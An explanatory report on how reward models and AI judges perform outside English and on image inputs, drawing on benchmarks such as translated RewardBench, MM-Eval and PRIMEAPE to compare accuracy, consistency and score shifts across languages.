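# Open reward models for non-English and vision-language inputs

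## What is a reward model, and what changes outside English text?

A reward model scores an answer, or picks the better of two, as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use reward models late in building a chatbot. By then the underlying language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, can already write fluently on most subjects, but it has not been trained specifically to give answers that people find correct, useful and safe. Nobody has managed to write a formula for those qualities, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. A reward model learns from many such choices to judge new answers on its own.

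Developers train and evaluate reward models primarily on English text, according to *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a test in 23 languages. People also ask chatbots questions in Hindi and Indonesian, and some of those questions come with a photograph or a chart. A reward model will score any input the software accepts, but whether that score still tracks what a person would prefer depends partly on how the model produces it.

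### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair holds one prompt and two answers to it, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, if the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, one answer might name Canberra and the other, in equally good prose, Sydney. The label records that the Canberra answer is better, but not by how much. In the early systems, human raters supplied the labels. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Every two answers in a ranking make a pair, so one prompt yields 6 to 36 pairs. Some newer projects use another model to label the pairs. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) describes a data set in which either GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model, or an automatic checker chose the better answer.

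To turn pairs into scores, most reward models rely on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer over another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the training loss from that assumption:

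loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its learned numbers, to reduce the average loss over all pairs. This loss falls when chosen answers outscore rejected ones.

Suppose the reward model gives the Canberra answer 1.2 and the Sydney answer 0.4. The margin is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. Suppose that when the prompt and both answers are translated into Swahili, the scores become −0.1 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney. The margin is then −0.3, σ(−0.3) is about 0.43, and the loss rises to about 0.85. (A model with no preference would have a loss of about 0.69.) The model now prefers the wrong answer, although the facts and the label have not changed. In training, the size of the loss gradient with respect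 to the margin is 1 − σ(margin), which is about 0.57 for the Swahili pair and 0.31 for the English one. If the training data is all in English, the Swahili pair is not in it, so the model gets no correction from this mistake.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. A reward model could score every Swahili answer three points below its English equivalent and have the same loss as if it scored them equally. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and the loss does not make them comparable across prompts or languages.

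### What developers do with the scores

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning. The language model in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many thousands of repetitions, the language model would drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximising the average of r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and a frozen reference copy. Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, and β is a number that sets how strict the penalty is. One reason they give for the penalty is that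 the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from.

Outside English, the penalty for moving away from the reference model may not keep answers where the reward model's scores are reliable. The penalty measures distance from the reference model's answers to the same prompt. If the reward model wasn't trained on the prompt's language, its scores may be unreliable from the very first answer, when the penalty is still zero.

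A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N answers from a language model, scores them all and keeps the top one, with no training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tried this as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling also trains the language model on the selected answers. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers each. Taking the best answer per prompt keeps one answer for every prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. If the fifth prompt were the only one in Bengali, and the reward model scored all Bengali text a little low, this second method would leave Bengali out of the training set even if the model ranked the Bengali answers correctly.

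### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

A language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a probability for each possible next token. A *scalar reward model* replaces that layer with a small one, the reward head, that outputs a single number. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) write this score as the inner product of a learned vector u and the hidden representation h of the prompt and answer together. Usually, h is the network's state at the last token, after it has processed the whole prompt and answer. The model scores each answer separately and quickly, but doesn't explain the score. Some papers call such models classifiers or discriminative reward models.

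A *generative reward model* keeps the ordinary output layer and gives its verdict as text. It may be a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or one trained specifically as a judge. A widely copied prompt, which Lambert reprints, contains a question and two answers, with instructions to write a short explanation and then give a verdict of A, B or tie in a fixed format. It also includes instructions to ignore the answers' length and order. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, which is called position bias, and the instruction to ignore order may not prevent this.

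*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several such designs for judges that read images. One outputs only "1" or "2". Another writes out its reasoning first, which makes the verdict easier to inspect but takes much more computation. A hybrid writes a critique and then passes it to a reward head that produces a number, so a bad critique leads to a bad score.

The *implicit* reward model is a by-product. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the method of Rafailov and colleagues for training a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model first. They show that the trained model nevertheless defines a reward:

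r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the trained model gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model. The term Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raised the log-probability of the Canberra answer by 5 and lowered that of the Sydney answer by 3. Leaving out the shared Z(x) term, the implied rewards are 0.5 and −0.3, and the margin is 0.8 again.

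The same data, loss and starting model can produce either a scalar or an implicit reward model. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six small language models and found the implicit ones less robust when they paraphrased the test answers or translated them into another language. They argue that an implicit reward depends on the particular tokens in an answer, so raising it for one answer may not raise it, and may even lower it, for another with the same meaning. Translation changes nearly all the words. The implicit models did as well as the scalar ones or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code instead of the wording changing.

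### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench

To test a reward model, researchers give it preference pairs that it did not train on and count how often it scores the chosen answer higher. That share is its *pairwise accuracy*. Razin and colleagues use a formal definition that counts a tie as half. Random guessing gives 50%, so a model with 60% accuracy is only 10 points better than chance, and one below 50% favors the wrong answer more often than the right one. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5.

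The standard English test is RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*. Earlier work had mostly reused leftover portions of training data, where accuracy tops out between 60 and 70% because the human raters themselves disagree. For RewardBench the team looked instead for pairs with a reason, often a checkable one, why one answer is better. The main set has 2,985 pairs in four sections:

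- Chat (358 pairs) sets a good reply against a clearly weaker one.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions, and rejected answers that look polished but respond to a slightly different request.
- Safety (740) mixes prompts that a model should refuse with harmless ones that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code, and correct mathematics with flawed solutions.

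RewardBench's overall score averages over sections rather than over pairs, so a Chat pair counts on average about four times as much as a Reasoning pair. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with newly collected human prompts.

### How an image reaches a reward model

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and processes a sequence of these vectors. A vision-language model also takes images as input, converting them into vectors of the same kind and placing them in the same sequence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical open design from the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes features for each. A merger then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token as wide as the language model's own vectors. *VTCBench*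 (2025) calculates that an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 896 × 896 / (16 × 16 × 4), or 784 visual tokens, which the language model reads alongside the tokens of the question. LLaVA, an earlier and simpler design, converts image features into the language model's vectors with a single matrix multiplication (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

Adding a reward head to a vision-language model works as it does for a text model. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the reward model of that name from an open model with seven billion parameters. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that computes a score from the hidden state after the answer's last token, and trained the model with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They kept the vision encoder frozen throughout to preserve what it had learned from far more images, so preference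 training cannot teach it to recognize anything new, such as small print in a script it handles badly.

### What "open" covers

Developers can publish a model's weights, training data and code separately, and "open" may refer to any of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most models people call open source are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them, but the training code and data stay private. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition*, reserves the term "open source" for models that come with the code and information about the data. A reward model's weights are separate from those of the chatbot it helped to train, so developers can also choose whether to publish them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists these weights as a separate component.

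Skywork-VL Reward is only partly open. Its weights are public, but its training data combine public sets with roughly 50,000 comparisons that the company collected in-house. One of the public sets is the one behind LLaVA-Critic, an open judge of answers about images. With the weights, an outsider can test how the score changes when the model is given translated pairs or the wrong picture, but cannot find out how much Swahili the training pairs contained.

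### Two ways to fail

A judge can go wrong on a Swahili answer or a bar chart because it processes the input poorly. It may lack the vocabulary to tell a true sentence from a false one, or it may misread the height of a bar. More Swahili training data or a better vision encoder should help.

A reward model can also score answers using cues that require neither the language nor the image. Length is the obvious candidate. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its reward. Length largely survives translation, and it can be detected without the image. The training objective does not discourage this, because both answers in a pair share the same prompt and image, and anything in their wording that predicts the label lowers the loss. When such a pattern works without the image, it is called a *text-only shortcut*.

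Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the two faults. If the better answers in a test set are also longer, a judge that only measures length will score well in any language. For images, the doubt is about *grounding*, the extent to which the verdict depends on what the image shows. Testing it requires changing the image while keeping the text the same.

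## How much accuracy do reward models lose on translated tests?

A simple way to check whether a reward model works outside English is to translate an English test and run the model on it. Gureja and colleagues did this with RewardBench in 2024. Generative judges lost about 3 points of accuracy on average, while scalar and implicit ones lost more than 8. Stronger judges have since closed much of the gap, so these figures are a 2024 baseline and a poor guide to how accurate current models are, but they still show which types lost more.

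### Translating RewardBench

The team translated RewardBench's prompts and answers with Google Translate. For some pairs, the preference label no longer holds because the better answer in English isn't better in the new language. For example, one prompt asks for two rhymes for "moon", and the chosen answer is "soon" and "loon", but in most languages the translated words don't rhyme. The team checked the translations by hand and removed pairs that contained several translation errors or depended on English spelling, vocabulary or grammar. They also removed some coding questions, such as those on Excel functions, that machine translation handles badly.

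This removed 116 pairs (62 from Chat, 49 from Chat Hard, four from Safety and one from Reasoning) and left 2,869. Each remaining pair exists in 23 language versions, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately.

To check whether the labels were still right after translation, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish read a sample of pairs and picked the better answer. They agreed with the label in 80 to 87% of cases before the filtering and corrections, and in 94 to 98% afterwards. Most of the disagreements came from Safety pairs in which an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team discussed these with the annotators and then updated the labels, so some of the later agreement comes from that discussion. That makes the higher range less reassuring. It would also help to know how often English speakers agree with the English labels, because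 people disagree about English pairs too.

### The drop by type of judge

Gureja and colleagues published scores for 23 models: 14 generative judges, five implicit reward models and four scalar ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average across the languages, 83.5%, followed by GPT-4o with 81.1%. Models that did well in English mostly did well in translation (the correlation between the two scores was 0.92). The worst generative judge lost 6 points, while the worst scalar and the worst implicit model each lost more than 13.

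Four scalar models are weak evidence for a claim about the whole type. The types also differed in model size and input. The generative group included GPT-4 Turbo and several models with 70 billion parameters or more, while the others were mostly small. The prompt for the generative judges also named the language of the question and the language the answer should be in, whereas a scalar model gets only the question and the answer. Size can't be the whole explanation, because two models of similar size lost accuracy in very different places. These were Gemma 2 9B, a generative judge, and URM Llama 3.1 8B, a scalar model, which had almost the same multilingual average (76.6% and 76.2%).

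### The drop by category

The table below shows the percentage-point change in accuracy between English RewardBench and the average over the translated versions for the ten models with the highest multilingual scores.

| Model | Type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | generative | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | generative | −2.8 | −6.0 | −4.2 | −2.8 |
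| Gemma 2 9B | generative | −0.6 | −6.5 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | generative | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | generative | −1.8 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | generative | −2.4 | −9.1 | +2.9 | −2.1 |
| Command R+ | generative | −0.8 | −3.8 | −9.6 | −2.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | scalar | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | scalar | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
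| Tülu 2 13B DPO | implicit | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

Most of the difference between the generative judges and the other models is in Chat, where the better reply is usually obvious. None of the seven generative judges lost more than 2.8 points there, while the other three models lost between 10 and 21. In Chat Hard, where the contrasts are subtler, all ten models did worse in translation, and the generative judges lost slightly more than the others, about 6 points on average against 5. Generative judges therefore seem to still recognize obvious differences in quality after translation but miss some of the subtle ones.

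Accuracy fell least on the reasoning section, where two models improved slightly. This is unsurprising, since much of that section involves choosing the correct piece of code, and code stays much the same when the surrounding text is translated.

The losses in Chat may be smaller than the table suggests. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck et al., 2026) retested two of the same scalar models on a sample that seems to have been about 100 pairs per category and language. URM scored 97% on Chat in English and averaged 85% in the other languages, a loss of 12 points, compared with 21 in the original study. BTRM lost under 2 points, compared with 10. The two studies used different samples, and the rerun counted ties as correct, but it's not clear that this explains such a large discrepancy. It's fairly certain that scalar models can fail badly on easy translated pairs, because URM scored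 only 56% in Hebrew in the rerun, but much less certain how much they lose in a typical language.

### Differences between languages

An average over 23 languages can hide poor accuracy in a few of them. URM scored 79.8% in Spanish but 64.0% in Hebrew. Gemma 2 9B, with nearly the same average, ranged only from 74.3% in Korean to 77.8% in Dutch and Portuguese. URM would be slightly better than Gemma for a Spanish chatbot, but 11 points worse in Hebrew.

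URM has the same underlying network as Llama 3.1 8B, which Gureja and colleagues also tested as a prompted judge. In Spanish, Llama scored 66.0%, almost 14 points below URM. In Hebrew, Llama scored 64.1% and URM 64.0%. The comparison is imperfect because Llama writes out a verdict while URM produces a number, but it suggests that what URM learned from preference training carried over to Spanish and gave almost no benefit in Hebrew.

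Some languages are harder for most judges. The study's text gives an average of 68.7% for Portuguese, the highest, and 62.8% for Arabic, the lowest. Averaging the published scores of all 23 models instead puts Portuguese first at 70.5% and Persian last at 64.1%. Either way, the gap is about six points.

The team looked for an explanation in three properties of the languages:

- **Resource level.** A widely used scale runs from 0, for languages with almost no data available for training and testing, to 5, for those with the most. Accuracy tended to rise with the class.
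- **Language family.** The Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families averaged about 67.5%, and the Afro-Asiatic and Turkic ones about 62.5%.
- **Script.** Judges did best on languages written in Latin or Cyrillic letters.

These effects are hard to separate with so few languages. Turkish is the only Turkic language in the set, and Arabic and Hebrew are the only Afro-Asiatic ones. Resource level alone doesn't explain the ranking. The 23 models averaged 64.7% on Hindi and 64.1% on Persian, both Indo-European languages in class 4, but 68.6% on Indonesian, which is in the lower-resource class 3. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, while Hindi and Persian do not, so script may matter more than the quantity of data here.

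The benchmark also provides little evidence about languages with very scarce data. Every version except traditional Chinese is in class 3 or above, and languages such as Swahili are missing.

### Verdicts that change with the language

If a judge scores 80% in English and 80% in Indonesian, it looks as if nothing has changed. But it might be getting different pairs wrong in each language. Gureja and colleagues therefore compared each judge's verdicts on the same pair in English and in translation, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic measures how often two sets of verdicts agree, after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce:

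κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a judge picks the chosen answer in 80 of 100 English pairs and in 80 of the same pairs in Indonesian. It is right in both languages on 70 pairs, wrong in both on 10, right only in English on 10, and right only in Indonesian on 10, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Two independent sets of verdicts, each right 80% of the time, would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If the verdicts had differed on only four pairs, two in each direction, accuracy would still be 80% in both languages but kappa would be about 0.88.

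No judge in the study reached a kappa of 1, and the more accurate judges weren't always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B had a higher average accuracy than Llama 3 70B (76.6% against 71.8%), but Llama's verdicts changed less between English and the other languages. Consistency matters for training apart from accuracy, because a chatbot trained with an inconsistent judge could learn to answer the same question differently in English and Indonesian, even if the judge's benchmark accuracy is the same in both languages.

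The team also compared six generative judges' English and Indonesian verdicts on each pair. Many pairs showed weak or even negative agreement. Most of these were in Chat, which is surprising because generative judges lost so little accuracy there. Flips in opposite directions could explain this, but so could the use of kappa, which can be low despite high agreement when almost all the verdicts are the same. If all six judges are right in English and five of them are right in Indonesian, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 5/6, so kappa is 0 even though only one verdict changed. Easy pairs would produce many such cases, so the Indonesian result is weak evidence that the judges are especially unstable in Chat.

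### Scores that change with the language

The Bradley-Terry loss allows a judge to score one language higher than another, and neither accuracy nor kappa would reveal this, because both depend only on which answer wins. To check for such a shift, Zhou and colleagues had four reward models and four prompted judges score each rejected answer from RewardBench and its translations separately.

The scores shifted in an unexpected direction. On a scale from 1 to 5, the prompted judges gave the same answers an average of 3.71 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models' average score was lowest in English, and their scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web (the rank correlation between score and amount of web text was −0.81).

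A fixed score cut-off, for instance to filter out unsafe answers, can accept very different shares of answers in different languages. With a single threshold for all languages, one scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, accepted 23% of the Safety answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, which does not reveal the problem. A separate correction for each language reduced the differences in acceptance by 61% on average, but it requires language-identification software, which can mislabel mixed text. The software labelled 44% of prompts with Hindi content in an English frame as English.

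Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain. Comparisons across languages support this, since scores were higher in languages whose text the models predicted less well. But the pattern often fails within a single language. In Chat and Chat Hard, the less predictable answers mostly got lower scores. Language also still predicted the score after the team accounted for uncertainty, so uncertainty can't be the only cause.

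Translation could explain part of the difference. The team says professional human translators translated the text, but Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate. The English answers are originals and all the others are machine translations, which some judges may score higher. That wouldn't easily explain the difference between Hindi and Italian, unless the quality of the translations also differs.

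### Can reward models judge a translation?

RewardBench contains no questions that require knowledge of two languages, so Gureja and colleagues added some of their own. They started from MAPLE, a collection in which human translators scored five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. It covers translation between English and German and between English and Chinese, in both directions. For the easy set, the team paired the best of the five translations with the worst. For the hard set, they paired two of the remaining three whose ratings were similar but at least half a point apart. Each set has 100 pairs for each of the four directions, so the two sets total 800 pairs.

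GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy, 82.5%. It scored 93% on the easy pairs and 72% on the hard ones, and the other leading judges showed a similar drop. On the easy pairs, most judges did better on translations from English than into English. On the hard German pairs, GPT-4o did better on translations into English (71%, compared with 61% into German), but GPT-4 Turbo did better on translations into German (66%, compared with 62.5% into English). Each figure comes from only 100 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so most of these differences are too small to interpret.

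The scalar models did surprisingly well here. Eurus RM 7B averaged only 67.3% on the main benchmark but came fourth on this one with 80.0%. URM and BTRM scored 79.8% and 79.0%, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, a far larger generative judge. These models can generally tell good German and Chinese from bad, so their loss of accuracy on translated chat must have another cause. But both languages have plenty of training data, and the result may not hold for Hebrew or Hindi, where the same models did worst.

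### Is the judge at fault, or the translation?

A judge may do worse on a translated pair because it misinterprets a good translation, or because the translation blurred the difference between the two answers. In the second case, a careful human reader would do worse too.

The strongest evidence that the losses come from the judges rather than the translations is that every judge read the same text. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.6 points in Chat, while URM lost 20.8. If the translations had destroyed the information needed to tell the answers apart, Gemma couldn't have told them apart either. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports that a newer open-weight judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged 90.8%, more than 7 points above GPT-4 Turbo's score in 2024. Many of the pairs that the 2024 judges got wrong must therefore still have been decidable in translation.

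Changing the judge's behaviour while keeping the text fixed leads to the same conclusion. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-14B, another open-weight judge, on the translated pairs in three ways. It scored 88.4% with both instructions and reasoning in English. Translating the instructions into the language of the pair lowered accuracy to 87.6%, and making the model reason in that language as well lowered it to 82.5%. The answers under comparison were identical each time, so the quality of Google Translate's output cannot explain this loss of almost 6 points. A developer using a prompted judge can therefore lose more accuracy by choosing the wrong language for the reasoning than the average generative judge lost through translation in 2024.

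Translation quality affects scores. Gureja and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model, and ran ten judges on both versions. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate, which the team considers the better translator. Good human translation might raise scores further, but the team didn't test this, and doing so would require text that people wrote or translated themselves.

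Translating everything back into English before judging it may not solve the problem. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that this gave unreliable scores, probably because translation had distorted the answers.

Translation, then, probably explains only a small part of the loss of more than 8 points in the scalar and implicit models of 2024, but it could explain most of the smaller loss in newer generative judges. Anugraha and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 90.3% in English and 89.1% in translation, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 88.0% to 84.5%. These gaps are approximate because the English scores include pairs that filtering removed from the translated versions. Most of the loss is in Chat Hard, where GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-14B each lost about 4 points, while their scores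 in the other sections changed by less than 1.5 points. Either the translation or the judge could be responsible for the Chat Hard losses, since fine distinctions of wording are the most likely to be blurred by a machine translator and the most likely to be missed by a judge in a language it knows less well.

Scalar models have improved too, though less evenly across languages. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose preference data is entirely in English, averaged 88.2% in the tests by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott. It averaged about 90.7% across German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies about 87.3% across the remaining versions. For the generative Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same calculation gives 91.3% for those six languages and 90.6% for the rest.

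## Do other multilingual tests find the same gap?

The translated RewardBench of Gureja and colleagues uses the same pairs in every language, so a low score in Hebrew can't come from harder questions. Its weakness is that all of its Hebrew is machine-translated. Other teams have built tests from different material, with labels from exam keys, native speakers or deliberate corruption of good answers. Where the questions are the same in every language, these tests mostly confirm that judges do worse in languages with little text on the web. They give much less support to the idea that judges do best in English, which ranks near the bottom on several tests with human labels.

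### Pairs made for each language

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, decided against translating whole preference sets, because a mistranslation can make a label wrong. Their test has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, among them Swahili, Basque and Galician, though no core subset covers more than 11. The five core subsets come from very different places:

| Subset | Languages | Pairs | Text | Label |
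|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | 1,970 | Existing maths questions, with solutions that Qwen2.5-72B wrote in each language | The solution with the correct final answer wins |
| Chat | 7 | 444 | Conversations that people wrote | Human rankings |
| Linguistics | 6 | 450 | Questions on rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order, from word lists for each language | The correct answer wins |
| Language Hallucination | 7 | 1,203 | English prompts that GPT-4o translated and native speakers corrected, with GPT-4o's answers | The answer with foreign words inserted loses |
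| Safety | 10 | 914 | Unsafe prompts and answers from Google Translate, with new refusals from GPT-4o-mini | The refusal wins |

The team ran four commercial models, three open generative judges and five open reward models. Their published totals average about 67%, although the paper's text gives 68.9%. An open scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, came first with 76.2%, ahead of GPT-4 with 74.6%. Its lead comes entirely from Safety, where Skywork scored 81.7% and GPT-4 42.6%. Over the other four subsets, GPT-4 averages 82.6% and Skywork 74.8%, so the overall ranking doesn't clearly contradict the translated RewardBench, where generative judges held up better. Eight of the 12 judges scored below 50% on Safety, which means they usually preferred the harmful answer to the refusal, as a judge that rewards only helpfulness would in any language.

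Son and colleagues classed languages that make up 0.1% or less of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, as low-resource. In these languages accuracy was 12.8% lower than in English on Linguistics and 18.4% lower on Safety. On Reasoning the trend was reversed. They attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B writing persuasive wrong solutions in languages it handles well and obviously bad ones in languages it doesn't, which makes the low-resource pairs easier. Having a model write answers separately in each language avoids translation errors, but it makes the difficulty of the test vary by language.

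### Scores that drift to the middle

A sixth subset, Language Consistency, covers the same content in 122 languages. It uses Belebele, a reading test that human translators produced in all of them. The good answer is a real passage with its question and answer choices, and the bad one mixes parts from different passages. Each language has 50 items, which the team kept easy so that language would be the main variable.

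Each judge scored the good and bad versions separately. If ΔS_i is the average score of the good versions minus that of the bad ones in language i, the team's Language Consistency Index over N languages is

LCI = (1/N) Σ ΔS_i / max ΔS

where max ΔS is the largest difference in any language. Suppose a judge separates good from bad by 4 points in English, 3 in Hindi and 1 in Amharic. Its index is (4/4 + 3/4 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.67. The commercial judges came close to 0.8 or above it, while the open ones struggled to exceed 0.6. The index measures only evenness, so a judge that separates good from bad weakly but equally in all languages would still score 1.

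The fewer resources a language had, the lower the good versions scored and the higher the bad versions scored. This helps explain why Zhou and colleagues, who scored only rejected answers, found that reward models tend to give higher scores in lower-resource languages. With good answers included, the pattern looks more like a failure to tell good answers from bad ones than like leniency.

An average score near the middle can result from extreme errors in both directions rather than cautious scoring. Prometheus2-8x7B, an open generative judge, gave one good test item a 5 in English but a 1 in Malayalam, where its feedback described a disconnect between question and passage that didn't exist. It gave a bad item a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, where it praised the match between passage and question.

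Son and colleagues also tested whether scores on their benchmark, *MM-Eval*, predict how well reward models do on a practical task. Five reward models each tried to pick the best of 32 solutions to competition maths problems in several languages. Their success correlated closely with *MM-Eval* scores (R² = 0.85, p = 0.03) and hardly at all with scores on RewardBench or its translated version. This is encouraging, but the test covered only five models and one task, and maths solutions are also the largest part of *MM-Eval*, so it doesn't show that the benchmark would predict success at picking chat answers.

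### A test where English comes second to last

In *PRIMEAPE* (November 2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues published 2,205 pairs of model answers in seven languages, all labelled by humans. They translated 20 English instructions by hand into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian Bokmål and Yoruba. English has another 105 instructions. Five models answered each instruction in its own language, and the researchers paired each answer with every other answer to the same instruction. One annotator compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing A, B or a tie for each, and someone else reviewed the work.

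The team tested 12 prompted judges, eight of them open-weight, and no scalar reward models. Because ties count as a verdict, the main measure is macro-F1 instead of pairwise accuracy. For each of the three verdicts, F1 combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) with recall (how often the judge gives that verdict when the annotators did). Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The scores below are averaged over the five criteria, and the human ties column shows how often the annotators saw no difference.

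| Language | Macro-F1, mean of 12 judges | Macro-F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human ties | Readable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 52.0 | 65.5 | 29.1% | 92.3% |
| Urdu | 44.3 | 54.2 | 51.7% | 93.9% |
| Spanish | 37.4 | 48.1 | 49.1% | 96.8% |
| French | 35.6 | 41.6 | 58.6% | 99.2% |
| Norwegian | 35.1 | 44.4 | 51.5% | 92.0% |
| English | 32.2 | 42.5 | 58.9% | 86.1% |
| Yoruba | 31.4 | 49.7 | 35.1% | 73.3% |

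Hindi leads by a wide margin, and English ranks above only Yoruba. The English mean hardly changes (31.8) when Mikhailov and colleagues keep only the 19 instructions that all seven languages share, so the extra English instructions don't explain English's low rank.

Ties are a better explanation. Judges choose "tie" far less often than people do, so their scores fall more where annotators marked many ties. On overall quality, Hindi annotators called 2% of pairs a tie, against 14% in English. On naturalness, the figures were 2.5% in Hindi, 46.5% in English and 95.1% in French. The annotators probably had different standards for calling a tie, since it is hard to believe that French answers from the same five models were nearly always equally natural and Hindi answers almost never were. Ties can't explain everything, though, because Urdu has many ties and a high score.

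The English answers also came from older models than the answers in other languages, and they may have been harder to tell apart in quality. When the team swapped the order of the two answers, judges kept 71% of their verdicts in Hindi but only 60% in English, as one would expect if the English pairs were closer in quality. Macro-F1 also adds noise, because a few pairs can have a large effect on it. In Hindi, only about four of 200 pairs are ties on overall quality, but they determine a third of the macro-F1 for that criterion.

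*PRIMEAPE* is good evidence against a simple rule that judges agree with people most in English, but it isn't evidence that judges understand Hindi better. The paper warns against attributing the differences to language alone. Each pair also had only one annotator, so there is no way to tell how often two Hindi speakers or two English speakers would have agreed with each other.

### Verdicts that software can't read

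Yoruba has the lowest average score, but it isn't every judge's worst language. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in Yoruba than in English, French, Norwegian or Spanish. Much of the low average comes from weaker judges that often failed to give a verdict.

A generative judge has to write its verdict in a form that a program can recognize. In Yoruba, Microsoft's small open model Phi-4-mini did this for 1.9% of the verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B for 12.9%, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B for only 57.3%. The team counted every missing verdict as an error, so Llama's accuracy in Yoruba was 5.9%, although close to half of the verdicts it did give matched the annotator's.

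Unreadable verdicts were also a problem in English, but there they were easy to fix by rewording the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B gave a readable verdict only 31.3% of the time with the English prompt the team selected, and 99.4% of the time with a different wording. In Yoruba, none of the three wordings got a readable verdict from Phi-4-mini more than 5% of the time, or from Llama more than 40% of the time.

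The judging instructions were in Yoruba too, so the small models may have been able to compare the answers but failed to follow the instructions. Some of them might do better with English instructions. Anugraha and colleagues found that translating the instructions hurt performance only slightly, but their test didn't include Yoruba. A scalar reward model can't fail in this way, because it always returns a number. That isn't necessarily an advantage, since a developer can spot a missing verdict more easily than a meaningless score.

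### Decision models and misplaced confidence

A *decision model* is a language model fine-tuned to answer a question with fixed options by giving a probability for each one, without writing any text. Developers use such models to route requests or block harmful ones. Their software acts on the probability directly, for example by accepting any answer with a probability above 0.9 and passing the rest to a person. A decision model works as a judge when the question is about an answer, such as whether it is correct.

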